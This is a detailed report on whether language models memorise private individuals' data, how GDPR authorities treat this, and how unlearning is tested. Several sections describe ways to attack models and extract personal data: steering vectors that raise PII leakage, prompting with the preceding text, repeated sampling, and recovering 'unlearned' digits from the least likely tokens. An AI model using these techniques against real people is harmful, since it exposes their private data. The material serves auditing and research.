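A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off to suppress one can disrupt the others. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one concept. *PrivacyScalpel* (Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues, 2025) used this method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning both on the Enron emails.

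They first trained a probe on 41,952 passages, half of which contained an email address. The probe averaged the activations over each passage and predicted whether the passage contained an address. For Gemma, it worked best at layer 9, so they trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on that layer's activations. They then found the features most active around email addresses and set them to zero while the model was generating text.

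The team put 3,300 names into four templates to measure leakage. Gemma gave the right email address for 5.15% of these prompts, or about 680. Switching off 2,000 features cut the rate to 0.01% and lowered average accuracy on three question-answering tests only from 58.5% to 58.1%. Making a similar change directly to the neurons reduced leakage just as much, but accuracy fell to 55.4%. Another method, which pushed the active features away from the direction associated with email addresses, reduced leakage to 0.0%. For Llama, switching off 2,000 features also stopped all the leaks in the test.

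The features are useful for blocking email addresses, but the probe behind this work never had to distinguish one person's address from another's. The result also doesn't show that the model has lost the addresses, because its parameters stay the same. (Researchers do use probes to check whether unlearning has removed information.)

*Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) looks for a direction in a model's activations that makes it more likely to leak personal information, whatever the prompt. The method, UniLeak, has a model generate 200,000 texts and labels the email addresses, phone numbers and names in them. It then learns a vector for each layer that makes these details more probable when added to the activations of the first token. UniLeak doesn't need access to the training data.

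In February 2026, the team reported tests on GPT-Neo 125M, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on the Enron emails or on TREC, a set of emails from a web standards body. They added the vectors to two existing extraction attacks and counted how many different details the attacks extracted from the fine-tuning data. The count rose in 27 of 36 comparisons. In the largest increase, Llama produced 51,810 names from the Enron emails, up from 38,411. But with the same attack, the number of TREC email addresses extracted from Llama fell from 3,840 to 273.

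Some of the extra names may match the training data by chance, as happened with the German hospital records. UniLeak's directions also aren't specific to memorised details. In one test, they worked best when only 25% of the details used to learn them came from the fine-tuning data, and the researchers conclude that memorised and invented details share the same features. An auditor could still use the method to search more widely for Jane's number, because it often extracts details that other attacks miss.

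*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) uses probes to predict whether sharing a piece of information would be appropriate in a given context. A model could represent Jane's diagnosis as private without having learned what the diagnosis is.

The table separates these signals from those that could reveal something about a particular person.

| Study | What the internal signal distinguishes | Can it single out one person's details? |
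|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | One employer from another, given a name | Yes, for invented people |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Right answers from wrong ones about the same subject | Yes, for subjects with Wikidata entries |
| Chen and colleagues | Neurons needed for names, dates and similar details | No, people share them |
| Frikha and colleagues | Text with an email address from text without one | No |
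| Marchyok and colleagues | Activations that make a type of detail more likely | No |

An auditor can test any such signal by comparing Jane's real phone number with wrong numbers in the same format, as in the earlier control. The signal suggests that the model has learned something about her number only if it is consistently stronger for the real one.

### Tracing facts back to training text

A signal specific to Jane is easier to interpret if the auditor knows what the model was trained on. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2 and its public training data to compare facts in that data with facts the model could not have seen. If a model answers wrongly about a fact in its training data, a probe may help show whether the model learned it but failed to express it.

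The researchers counted how often the names of people, places and other entities occurred in the training text. They wrote four-option questions about frequent entities and about entities that appeared exactly once. For comparison, they used questions about events after March 2025, which OLMo 2 could not have learned about, and removed any of these that the models could answer without a list of options.

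The study reports that the 7-billion-parameter model encodes rare facts with a score of 84% but answers only 54% of the questions correctly. These numbers are on different scales, because the 84% is the average score that a linear probe gave to correct answers. A probe that gave 84% to every answer, right or wrong, would get the same result. A second classifier in the study allows a fairer comparison, because it scores all four options and picks the one with the highest score.

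| Questions for OLMo 2 7B | Model answers correctly | Classifier picks the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent entities | 86.5% | 90.8% |
| Entities that appear once | 53.6% | 75.7% |
| News quiz after the cutoff | 33.9% | 34.6% |
| Other current events after the cutoff | 32.9% | 52.9% |

For entities that appear once, the classifier scores 22 points higher than the model's own answers. But it also scores 52.9% on questions about current events that were not in the model's training data, where random choice would give 25%. The questions or their options must contain clues, and the classifier is better than the model at using them.

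The estimate of hidden knowledge depends on which unseen questions serve as the baseline. Compared with the current-events questions, a single appearance in the training data raises the classifier's accuracy by 23 points and the model's own accuracy by 21, so there is almost no hidden knowledge. Compared with the news quiz, the increases are 41 and 20 points, which suggests a great deal of hidden knowledge. A better baseline would be questions of the same kind about similar entities that never appear in the training data.

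The results are still relevant to Jane, because they suggest that a model can learn something from one mention. But even the rare entities in this study came from public databases of notable things and academic topics. Ye and colleagues also searched for exact names, so they could have missed text that described an entity in other words.

### No study of private individuals

A search of arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards found no study that uses probes to read the attributes of real private individuals. The closest experiments use invented biographies or people with public records. It is therefore unknown how often a model's activations reveal a fact about a private individual beyond what could be guessed from their name.

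Researchers could find out with OLMo 2 and volunteers who agree to share their details. They would search the training data for each volunteer, then form one group of people who appear in it and another of similar people who don't. Unlike invented people, the second group would have real occupations, so the researchers could measure how well a probe guesses the occupations of people the model has never read about. They would have to exclude volunteers who share a name with someone in the data, or check which person each page describes.

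Such a study would need to be fairly large. If the probe scored 80% on people in the data and 74% on the others, the researchers would need about 770 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, plus several hundred more to train the probe. That total is several times the number of people in the LMP2 study.

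## What data protection law asks of a provider

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives Jane Doe rights over data about her. She can ask an organisation what it holds, require it to correct errors and, in some cases, make it erase the data. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must meet these requests. For a language model, the controller is usually the provider. If the clinic's newsletter is in the provider's training data, Jane's rights apply to that copy. Whether they also apply to the finished model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

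### Whether a model contains personal data

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models don't store personal data. Training splits text into tokens and adjusts the weights to reflect how tokens relate to one another, so on this view the finished weights hold no information about an identifiable person. People could still use their rights against the training data and a chatbot's outputs, but not against the model. The Danish authority took a similar position in 2023 guidance for public bodies, treating a model as the result of processing personal data but not normally as personal data itself.

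The argument about tokens is weak. Splitting Jane's phone number into tokens doesn't protect her if the model can put them back in the right order, as GPT-2 did with one little-known person's fax number.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took up the question because they had no common position. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the authorities conclude that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so a model trained on such data is not always anonymous. A model designed to answer questions about people in its training data never is. Any other model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

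- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone obtains such data by querying it, whether or not they meant to

Both depend on the "means reasonably likely to be used" by the provider or anyone else. An authority should consider the cost and time involved, the available technology, what other information an attacker could get, and who could access the model, including people who were never supposed to.

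The likelihoods must be insignificant for "any data subject", so a low average is not enough. Suppose a model was trained on pages about 10 million people, and an attacker with a realistic budget could obtain the phone numbers of 100 of them. The average risk is 1 in 100,000, but for those 100 people exposure is almost certain, so the model should fail the test.

The European Data Protection Board considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to the later use of an unlawfully trained model if the provider first made the model anonymous and the use involves no personal data. If the model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it has to check whether the developer trained it unlawfully.

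The opinion guides national authorities but doesn't bind courts. In November 2025, two courts gave different answers to a similar question in copyright law within a week of each other. A Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that simple prompts could extract. The High Court in London held that an image model from Stability AI was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the training images. The rulings show that judges also disagree about what a model contains, although the models and evidence differed and the rulings don't settle what counts as personal data.

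### CNIL's method for providers

The French authority, CNIL, turned the EDPB's test into a procedure. In CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a provider starts by looking for signs that a model may have memorised personal data. These include:

- names, addresses or exact dates of birth in the training data
- rare records and duplicates
- many parameters relative to the amount of training data
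- training without differential privacy, or fine-tuning on personal data
- a model that generates content similar to its training data
- published attacks that succeeded on comparable models

A model trained on unedited web text shows enough of these signs that CNIL considers attack tests necessary. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a model is safe. The ratio of parameters to data, for instance, doesn't show how often one person's profile appeared in the training text. Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 1,900 tokens for every parameter, but a profile could still have appeared 64 times.

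The provider then attacks its own model, starting with the easiest methods. CNIL gives the example of a hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the web data used in the original training, but none from the reports. The hospital can stop there if it assumes that the medical data is just as easy to extract and protects it accordingly, which may require much stricter safeguards. Or it can try more difficult attacks to find out how exposed the medical data is.

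Finally, the provider documents its measures for each data source, the attackers it considered (from weakest to strongest), the test results and the remaining risks. The EDPB also wants to know who ran the tests, when and how. If an authority can't confirm from these records that the measures worked, it can conclude that the provider has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. An authority can therefore act without Jane having to prove that a model memorised her number. Both authorities also warn that a record of one failed attack is no evidence that the model would resist a different one.

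CNIL assesses a product separately from the model inside it. A chatbot may fall outside the GDPR even if the GDPR applies to its model, provided that users can't reach or copy the model and that measures such as output filters make extraction of personal data sufficiently unlikely. The provider must always test this. An output filter can't make extraction sufficiently unlikely if anyone can download the model's weights.

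If someone extracts personal data from a model that its provider had declared anonymous, the provider has to consider whether this is a data breach. If the breach puts people at risk, the provider must notify CNIL within 72 hours, and if the risk is high, it must also inform the people affected. CNIL might not hold the provider liable if the provider's analysis was sound and the attack relied on an unforeseeable advance. In serious cases, however, CNIL can require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

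Many providers would struggle to run these tests, because most attack code comes from research experiments and there is no standard way to apply it. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced a project to build a shared testing library, at least partly open source. CNIL's partners are the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government digital expertise centre PEReN and a research project led by the institute Inria. The project began in June 2025 and was planned to last 18 months. In early 2026, CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI) : Test de la librairie PANAME* (2026) invited companies, laboratories and public bodies to try the library. Testing was due to start in April, and publication was planned for autumn 2026.

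Volunteers indicate on the application form whether they can supply the comparison models, or "shadow models", that some membership tests need, but this is optional. They must make sure that nobody bases a decision about an individual on the results. During this phase, PANAME could therefore help to assess a model but not to decide Jane's request.

### Asking what the provider holds

Suppose Jane asks the provider what data it has about her. She can ask by letter or even orally. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the provider has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

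The provider can search its training data for Jane. CNIL expects providers that collect web pages to keep each page's address, so that they can tell people where their data came from (*Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, 2024). Under Article 15, Jane can also ask for a copy of the data and ask who received it.

But "Jane Doe" may match forty people. Under Article 11, a provider doesn't have to collect or keep extra information only to identify people who make requests. If it can't identify Jane, it must tell her so where possible, and she can then supply more information. If she gives the address of the newsletter page, the provider can probably find that page, but not an old forum thread she has forgotten.

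Finding Jane in the model is much harder. CNIL accepts that providers generally can't tell which weights correspond to a particular person. It recommends that they prepare a list of carefully chosen queries to check what a generative model may have memorised about whoever makes a request, but it doesn't specify the queries. Since prompts containing only a name miss a lot, the list should also include the newsletter text that comes just before Jane's phone number.

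If the provider confirms that the model has memorised data about Jane, it must tell her. If it can't list everything the model has stored, it should give her the results of its investigation, including examples of outputs. If it finds nothing but can't rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends telling her that memorisation is "not impossible". That answer is honest, but almost everyone who asks could get it. Jane would learn more from the prompts used, the number of attempts and the upper limit they support for the success rate, such as the 1.2% per query calculated earlier for 256 failures.

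Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, warn that Article 11 could become a loophole, because a provider could refuse every request by saying that it can't identify anyone in its model. They also suggest that testing the model might conflict with Article 11, which they read as prohibiting a provider from processing extra information to identify someone. But under the article, a provider is only excused from having to process such information, and the article applies differently once Jane has supplied the information herself. Another concern they raise is that attacks might expose other people's data. Scoring Jane's phone number against random alternatives needn't reveal anything about anyone else, but the concern is more serious for broad attacks that make a model output whatever it has memorised.

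### Correction and erasure

Jane now asks the provider to erase her profile and phone number. Article 17 gives her this right only on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. Providers often rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis for training, which means they don't ask for consent but must weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. In May 2025 a court in Cologne accepted this basis in urgent proceedings and refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts.

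When a provider relies on legitimate interest, Jane can object for reasons related to her situation, such as a former partner trying to find her. The provider must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh hers.

Deleting the newsletter from the training data doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. The cleanest solution is to retrain the model without the page. CNIL says providers should consider this unless it would be disproportionate, which depends mainly on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its disclosure could do. Providers can handle many requests in one retraining run, but Article 12's three-month limit would require retraining roughly every quarter, even if the provider normally trains a new base model once a year.

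The retraining run estimated earlier would take more than 1.1 million processor hours, an enormous amount of computation for one person's request. If the run covered 10,000 requests, each would account for about 110 hours. That might be reasonable for removing a home address that a violent ex-partner could find, but not for removing a mention of a hobby.

Lawyers and authorities disagree about whether cost is a valid reason to refuse an erasure request. Graßhoff and colleagues cite Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, who argue that Article 17 entitles people to have a model fully retrained because no other method comes with a proven guarantee. They also quote a version of CNIL's guidance that allows a provider, in principle, to refuse because retraining costs so much. Article 17 mentions cost only in connection with telling other organisations about an erasure. CNIL instead relies on the provider's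 freedom to conduct a business, which lets authorities weigh each case but makes the outcome hard for Jane to predict.

A cheaper option is "unlearning", which changes the existing model to remove the effect of particular data. It is unclear whether anyone can prove that it worked. Developers can also use unlearning for rectification under Article 16, by removing a wrong fact and then training the model on the right one.

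The provider could also block any output that contains Jane's number. A filter works quickly and may protect her from most users, but it leaves the model unchanged, and Graßhoff and colleagues doubt that it can count as erasure except as an emergency measure. A filter that blocks her name would also affect every other Jane Doe. To handle her erasure request this way, the provider also has to keep some new record of the details it blocks.

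According to CNIL, a provider may refuse a request in several situations:

- It can demonstrate that it is unable to identify the person.
- The request is clearly unfounded or excessive.
- Another organisation is the controller.
- National or EU law restricts the right.
- Complying would seriously impede scientific, historical or statistical work.

The provider has to explain its reasons, and Jane can then complain to a data protection authority. CNIL also recommends acting before training begins. Providers can leave time between assembling a dataset and using it, and can keep a list of people who object to the collection of their data from particular sites. These steps would help Jane only if she knew the provider was about to use the newsletter.

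Search engines have dealt with erasure requests since 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Google Spain* case that people can ask them to remove certain results from searches for their name. Jane would send the address of the newsletter page, and the search engine would decide whether to stop showing the page in searches for "Jane Doe", though it would stay online. Her name and the address define exactly what to remove, and she could check the result with a single search.

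A language model has no such address, and it can express the same fact in many ways. A person might ask the provider to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain pages, or to stop it from ever outputting a particular phone number. The provider could satisfy either request without satisfying the other.

### Copies that the provider has passed on

Even a successful erasure may leave other copies of the model in use. Graßhoff and colleagues describe three situations:

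| How the provider offers the model | What it has to do after erasing Jane's data |
|---|---|
| Only as an online service | Update its own copy |
| To particular companies | Tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19) |
| As a public download | Take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request (Article 17) |

CNIL suggests that a provider could require its customers by contract to use only the latest version, but that is unrealistic for a public model. Meta reported in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times. The duty to alert everyone who might have a copy of a public model also covers only erasure. No comparable rule applies if Jane asks for a correction.

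Companies also fine-tune models, combine them and pass them on. Graßhoff and colleagues call the resulting models "models in the dark", because Jane and the original developer may both be unaware of them. If she complains to a company that runs a customer-service bot, it may correct its own version while the original model still contains her number. The original developer could correct that model if she complained there, but the bot may never receive the update.

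Releasing an updated model can also expose the deleted data. In some experiments, attackers who had both versions reconstructed the data by comparing them.

### False statements and guesses

So far Jane has objected to true information. The privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The chatbot falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year prison sentence, but it gave the right home town and the right number and gender of his children (Euronews, 2025). He has no public profile (Silicon UK, *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*), so he is a private individual in the sense used here.

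The complaint relies on Article 5, which requires personal data to be accurate. noyb sent it to the Norwegian authority in March 2025, and by October 2026 the Irish authority was handling it. The reports don't establish whether ChatGPT recalled the true details or guessed them. An auditor could investigate this by asking the same model version, with web search off, about other Norwegian men with similar names.

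Lawyers disagree about whether an invented statement is personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. CNIL considers an output personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, even if it is inaccurate, with a possible exception for systems that clearly label their output as fiction and happen to use a real person's name. The two positions may differ little in practice, because ChatGPT presented the murder story as fact.

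A false statement about someone is presumably still personal data, since the right to correction exists for inaccurate personal data. The Court of Justice has interpreted the term broadly. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of someone's partner can count as processing data about that person's sexual orientation, even though readers have to infer it. A model's guess about Jane's religion could therefore be personal data once the model outputs it. The EDPB's opinion also covers inaccurate data that someone obtains through statistical inference.

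The difference between recall and guessing still matters because it affects who is responsible and what erasure can achieve. CNIL says that if a model infers personal data from personal data in the prompt instead of drawing on its "memory", the user, not the provider, is responsible for the inferred data in the output.

| Output about Jane | How it arose | Would removing her data and retraining stop it? | Who is responsible, according to CNIL |
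|---|---|---|---|
| Her correct phone number | Recall of the newsletter | Yes, if it covers every copy | The provider |
| "She is a woman" | A guess from her first name | No | Unclear |
| "She lost her nursing licence" | Invention | Probably not | Unclear |
| "She is probably pregnant" | Inference from a message that a user pasted in | No | The user |

The two unclear cases arise because a name is also personal data. Read literally, CNIL's rule could make the Norwegian man responsible for the murder story, since he typed in his own name and the model may have made up the rest. CNIL can hardly have intended that. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so if a private user became responsible, there might be nobody to complain about. It would make more sense to hold the provider responsible whenever the prompt contains little more than a name.

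To stop a guess, the provider would have to filter the output or train the model to say that it doesn't know.

### A definition under negotiation

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under these changes, data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because it could be used to identify someone. This could have given providers a new argument that their models contain no personal data.

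The member states announced a different position on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the current definition and add rules on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes or similar substitutes. Their text would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could rely on legitimate interest and people would keep the right to object.

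noyb's *AI* (2026) describes this as "digital expropriation". The group argues that the new article would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful by default, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply anyway. Rudl describes the change more cautiously, and the right to object would still give Jane a way to challenge the use of her data. But if the text became law, she would find it harder to demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful.

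None of this was law by early December 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions can then negotiate a final text. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, so the rules could still change considerably.

In September 2025, the Court of Justice clarified the existing definition in a case involving the EU's Single Resolution Board. It held that pseudonymised data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key without being personal for everyone who receives the data. A company that downloads a model might use this to argue that it has no realistic way to obtain Jane's number, even if the developer does. This argument would often fail, because the newsletter is public and anyone with the weights can use its text as a prompt.

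California is clearer about models. Since January 2025, its consumer privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information", which is almost the opposite of Hamburg's view. The law may still do little for someone in Jane's situation, because it excludes much publicly available information and its right to deletion covers what a business collected from the consumer. A colleague wrote Jane's profile and the clinic put it online, so the provider didn't collect it from her.

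### What the law leaves open

None of these rules sets a numerical threshold for an "insignificant" likelihood. If an authority set one, providers would need very large tests to show that they met it. Suppose the authority required 95% confidence that an attack exposes fewer than 1 in 10,000 people. Even if the attack never succeeded, the provider would have to try it on about 30,000 randomly chosen people, which takes 7.7 million queries at 256 per person. Almost 1,000 people among 10 million could still be exposed, which is hard to reconcile with a legal test that applies to "any data subject".

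The law doesn't define the attacker either. In the PII-Scope experiments, an attacker who had the text before a phone number succeeded about 23 times as often as one who had only a name, so an authority's verdict on the same model could depend on which attacker it considered realistic. Someone with the newsletter already has Jane's number, which is a reason to ignore that attacker when estimating harm. But testing with the newsletter text gives better evidence of whether the model contains the number, and therefore whether she has anything to erase. The phrase "means reasonably likely to be used" doesn't settle whether the test should estimate harm or establish whether the model contains the number.

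Providers also have no standard test set. A provider could test only famous people, test only in English, or choose email addresses that follow an obvious pattern and then dismiss every correct answer as a guess. The authorities don't say whether a provider may subtract the answers that a comparison model would also get right. It should subtract them when testing whether the weights contain Jane's data. But when it tests whether a chatbot reveals her address to strangers, a correct guess can do the same harm as recall.

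## Testing whether a person's data has been removed

Suppose the provider tells Jane Doe that it has removed her newsletter profile and phone number, as she requested. That could mean three things. The provider may have deleted the page from its training data, which does not change the finished model. It may have suppressed the output, so that the chatbot no longer gives her number when asked. Or it may have changed the model to remove all of the page's influence. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that each outcome needs its own evidence. An inspector can check the provider's storage for the page, and anyone can ask the chatbot for the number, but it is much harder to test whether the page still influences the model.

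### Exact and approximate unlearning

The goal of unlearning is to match a comparison model retrained without the data. Even two such models would differ slightly by chance, so the definition compares probabilities. Let M be the training procedure, D the training data, F the texts to remove and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for any set S of possible models:

Pr[U(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D without F) ∈ S]

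Approximate unlearning only has to come close to the result of exact unlearning. Researchers can state how close with the same ε and δ as in differential privacy, and *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) describes exact unlearning as the case where both are zero. In practice, most methods for language models have no proven ε, so developers who call them "approximate" are hoping that the result is close.

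Retraining from scratch is the simplest exact way to remove data. Another method reduces the computation by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models, so that a deletion affects only one part. Lizzo and Heck (2026) conclude in *Unlearning in LLMs* that this second method is rarely practical for large language models, because it needs a special training process and far more storage.

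### How a fact can stay hidden

Gradient ascent adjusts a model's parameters to raise a text's negative log-likelihood, which training normally lowers. The method often damages unrelated abilities, so developers usually add a second objective to preserve the model's performance on other text.

Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of 90% as the next digit of Jane's number. Gradient ascent pushes this down to 0.01%, and the other nine digits share the rest. The model now gives a wrong number. But "7" has become the least likely of the ten digits, so someone who can see the probabilities can recover the number by choosing the least likely digit at each position. In a model never trained on the newsletter, there would be no reason for "7" to be especially unlikely.

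Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned two models on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then used five methods to remove some of these details. After one form of gradient ascent, DeepSeek-7B answered questions about the removed postcodes with nonsense. When the researchers picked the least likely letter or digit at each position, they recovered almost 97% of the postcode characters. They tested only five people's postcodes, but a control model trained without those postcodes showed no such effect.

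Another method trains the model to answer "I don't know". For birth years, this seemed to work until the researchers restricted the model to digits that could form a plausible year. Its answers were then off by an average of 0.6 years.

Other methods edit the model's internal representations. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. They subtract the model's average activations for other prompts, mostly about other people, from its activations for prompts about a person. The difference is a direction associated with that person. Whenever the activations point strongly in this direction, the software weakens that component and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers then use LoRA to train a small adapter to imitate the resulting answers.

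Editing a model with an adapter can block the usual route to a fact while leaving others open, and the original parameters remain underneath the adapter. In tests on public figures with Llama 3.1 8B, the person's name appeared in only 1.1% of ordinary answers after the edit. But indirect prompts, such as nicknames, clues and questions in other languages, still recovered the person 20% of the time, down from 64%. With a smaller Llama model, the name never appeared, so an auditor who read only the answers would have judged the edit a success. But words associated with the person were about three times as likely at the start of an answer as before the edit.

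### Asking again

Auditors can easily test a model with direct and paraphrased questions, but developers often train the model on such questions. Questions in other languages are a harder test. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly affects the language in which developers apply it, though it transfers somewhat between similar languages such as English and French. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that forgetting often spreads at least partly to other languages, and that it spreads more to Hindi and Chinese when they are written in Latin letters than when they are written in their own scripts.

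*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) suggests why a fact can survive in either case. Unlearning mainly changed the models' later layers, and the researchers could restore knowledge across languages by adding a vector to the activations, without retraining. An auditor also can't rely on a short list of difficult languages, because *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers 174 combinations of language and script, found that the languages with the worst transfer varied widely.

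Repeated sampling can also bring facts back. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated how often at least one of k answers would reveal the truth. They tested Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. NPO, or negative preference optimisation, is a more stable relative of gradient ascent. RULE, the researchers' own method, samples the model repeatedly during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the texts to remove.

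| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the removed authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model had never read about these authors, but with 128 attempts it gave a correct answer to 62% of the questions. Most of NPO's apparent leakage could therefore be guessing. If the goal is to match retraining, RULE has the opposite problem, because it gives correct answers far less often than the retrained model. RULE may suppress the facts very well, but the lack of correct answers could itself reveal that someone had asked to have them removed.

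Sampling settings matter too. When the software sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 20% of the probability, extra answers revealed almost nothing more. An audit with that setting would have missed most of the leakage.

Membership scores are less useful here. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried Min-K% on a model before and after unlearning. The AUC was 0.436 before and 0.424 after, both worse than chance, so the test couldn't detect a change. An auditor can also use probes, but these also pick up what the model can guess, so the auditor would need to compare their scores with those from a retrained model.

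### Retraining briefly to see whether the fact returns

In a relearning test, the auditor briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks whether the removed facts come back. Chen and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.2 3B, which they had first fine-tuned on Enron emails and news articles. They used 19 methods to remove a fifth of the personal details in the emails. They then asked the model for those details in three ways: directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on 50 examples. The table shows four of the methods. RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, changes the model's activations on the target texts.

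| Model | Direct question | With examples | After brief retraining | Score on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Trained without the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| "I don't know" training | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

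The control model reached 13.1% even though its fine-tuning data didn't include the emails. It may have guessed addresses from names, or Llama may have seen the public Enron archive in its original training. A fair measure subtracts this baseline:

share restored = (unlearned − control) / (original − control)

For gradient ascent, this is (54.3 − 13.1) / (60.6 − 13.1), or 87%. The addresses seemed to be gone when the model was asked for them directly, but a little retraining brought most of them back.

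RMU restored only 11%. However, its score on unrelated news questions also collapsed, so the model may have been too damaged to answer. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) similarly found, in relearning tests on 11 unlearned models, that those whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little, which could be mistaken for resistance to the attack.

Gradient ascent also affected people whose details the researchers had not tried to remove. The model gave their details in 0.4% of direct answers, down from 14.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the parameter changes for different people. In Jane's case, a provider might think it had removed her number when the model had become less likely to give out anyone's.

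The result can depend on the retraining text. *BLADE* (2026) tests its method by retraining on the removed texts themselves. That shows how quickly a model can relearn them, but a model retrained on Jane's newsletter could learn her number from the test. Unrelated text may be too weak to restore the removed knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few removed or closely related examples fully restored it, while unrelated examples didn't. The auditor therefore needs related text that omits the answer, plus a control model to check that the text doesn't reveal it.

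### When the test teaches the answer

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines three kinds of unlearning test: brief retraining, prompts that software optimises to draw out removed knowledge, and a measure of memorisation. The experiments applied the unlearning methods RMU and NPO to small open models and used the benchmarks TOFU and WMDP. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

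Researchers first fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about other authors. Phi-1.5 could not have known facts about those authors, so it must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that it had kept the facts.

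Optimised prompts can carry information as well. An earlier attack placed a string of 100 tokens before each WMDP biology question and reached about 55% accuracy. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold:

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

Each four-option answer takes two bits, so the correct answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits, which the string could in principle have held.

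To see whether this could happen in practice, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the test questions until it memorised them, then optimised a string on that copy. When they gave the string to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. That is plausible, but the original model may already have contained some of the answers, and the string may have made it better at multiple-choice questions.

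The problem is worse for a phone number, because a three-token prompt can encode all of it. Ten digits take about 33 bits, and three tokens can hold 45. If an auditor optimises a prompt until the model outputs Jane's number, the number may come from the prompt rather than from the model's training data. The auditor should check whether prompts of the same length can be optimised just as easily to produce random numbers.

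Results also depended on the form of the answer. With the optimised string, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9% of WMDP biology questions, but only 26.3% of its written answers were right. Brief retraining likewise restored the original accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially after NPO. Retraining also needed fewer examples when they had the same format as the unlearning data.

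The memorisation measure uses the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given text. If a short prompt produces a long text, most of the text must have come from the model. Here too, the ranking of methods changed with the task. NPO slightly reduced success when the model chose among four letters, but raised it above the original model's level when the model had to write the answer.

Feng and colleagues draw two principles from this: a test should add as little information as possible, and it should reflect how people will use the model. They recommend that auditors set and publish an "injection budget", report results for several answer formats, and treat clear memorisation after unlearning as proof that the unlearning failed. A test that found no memorisation would remain inconclusive.

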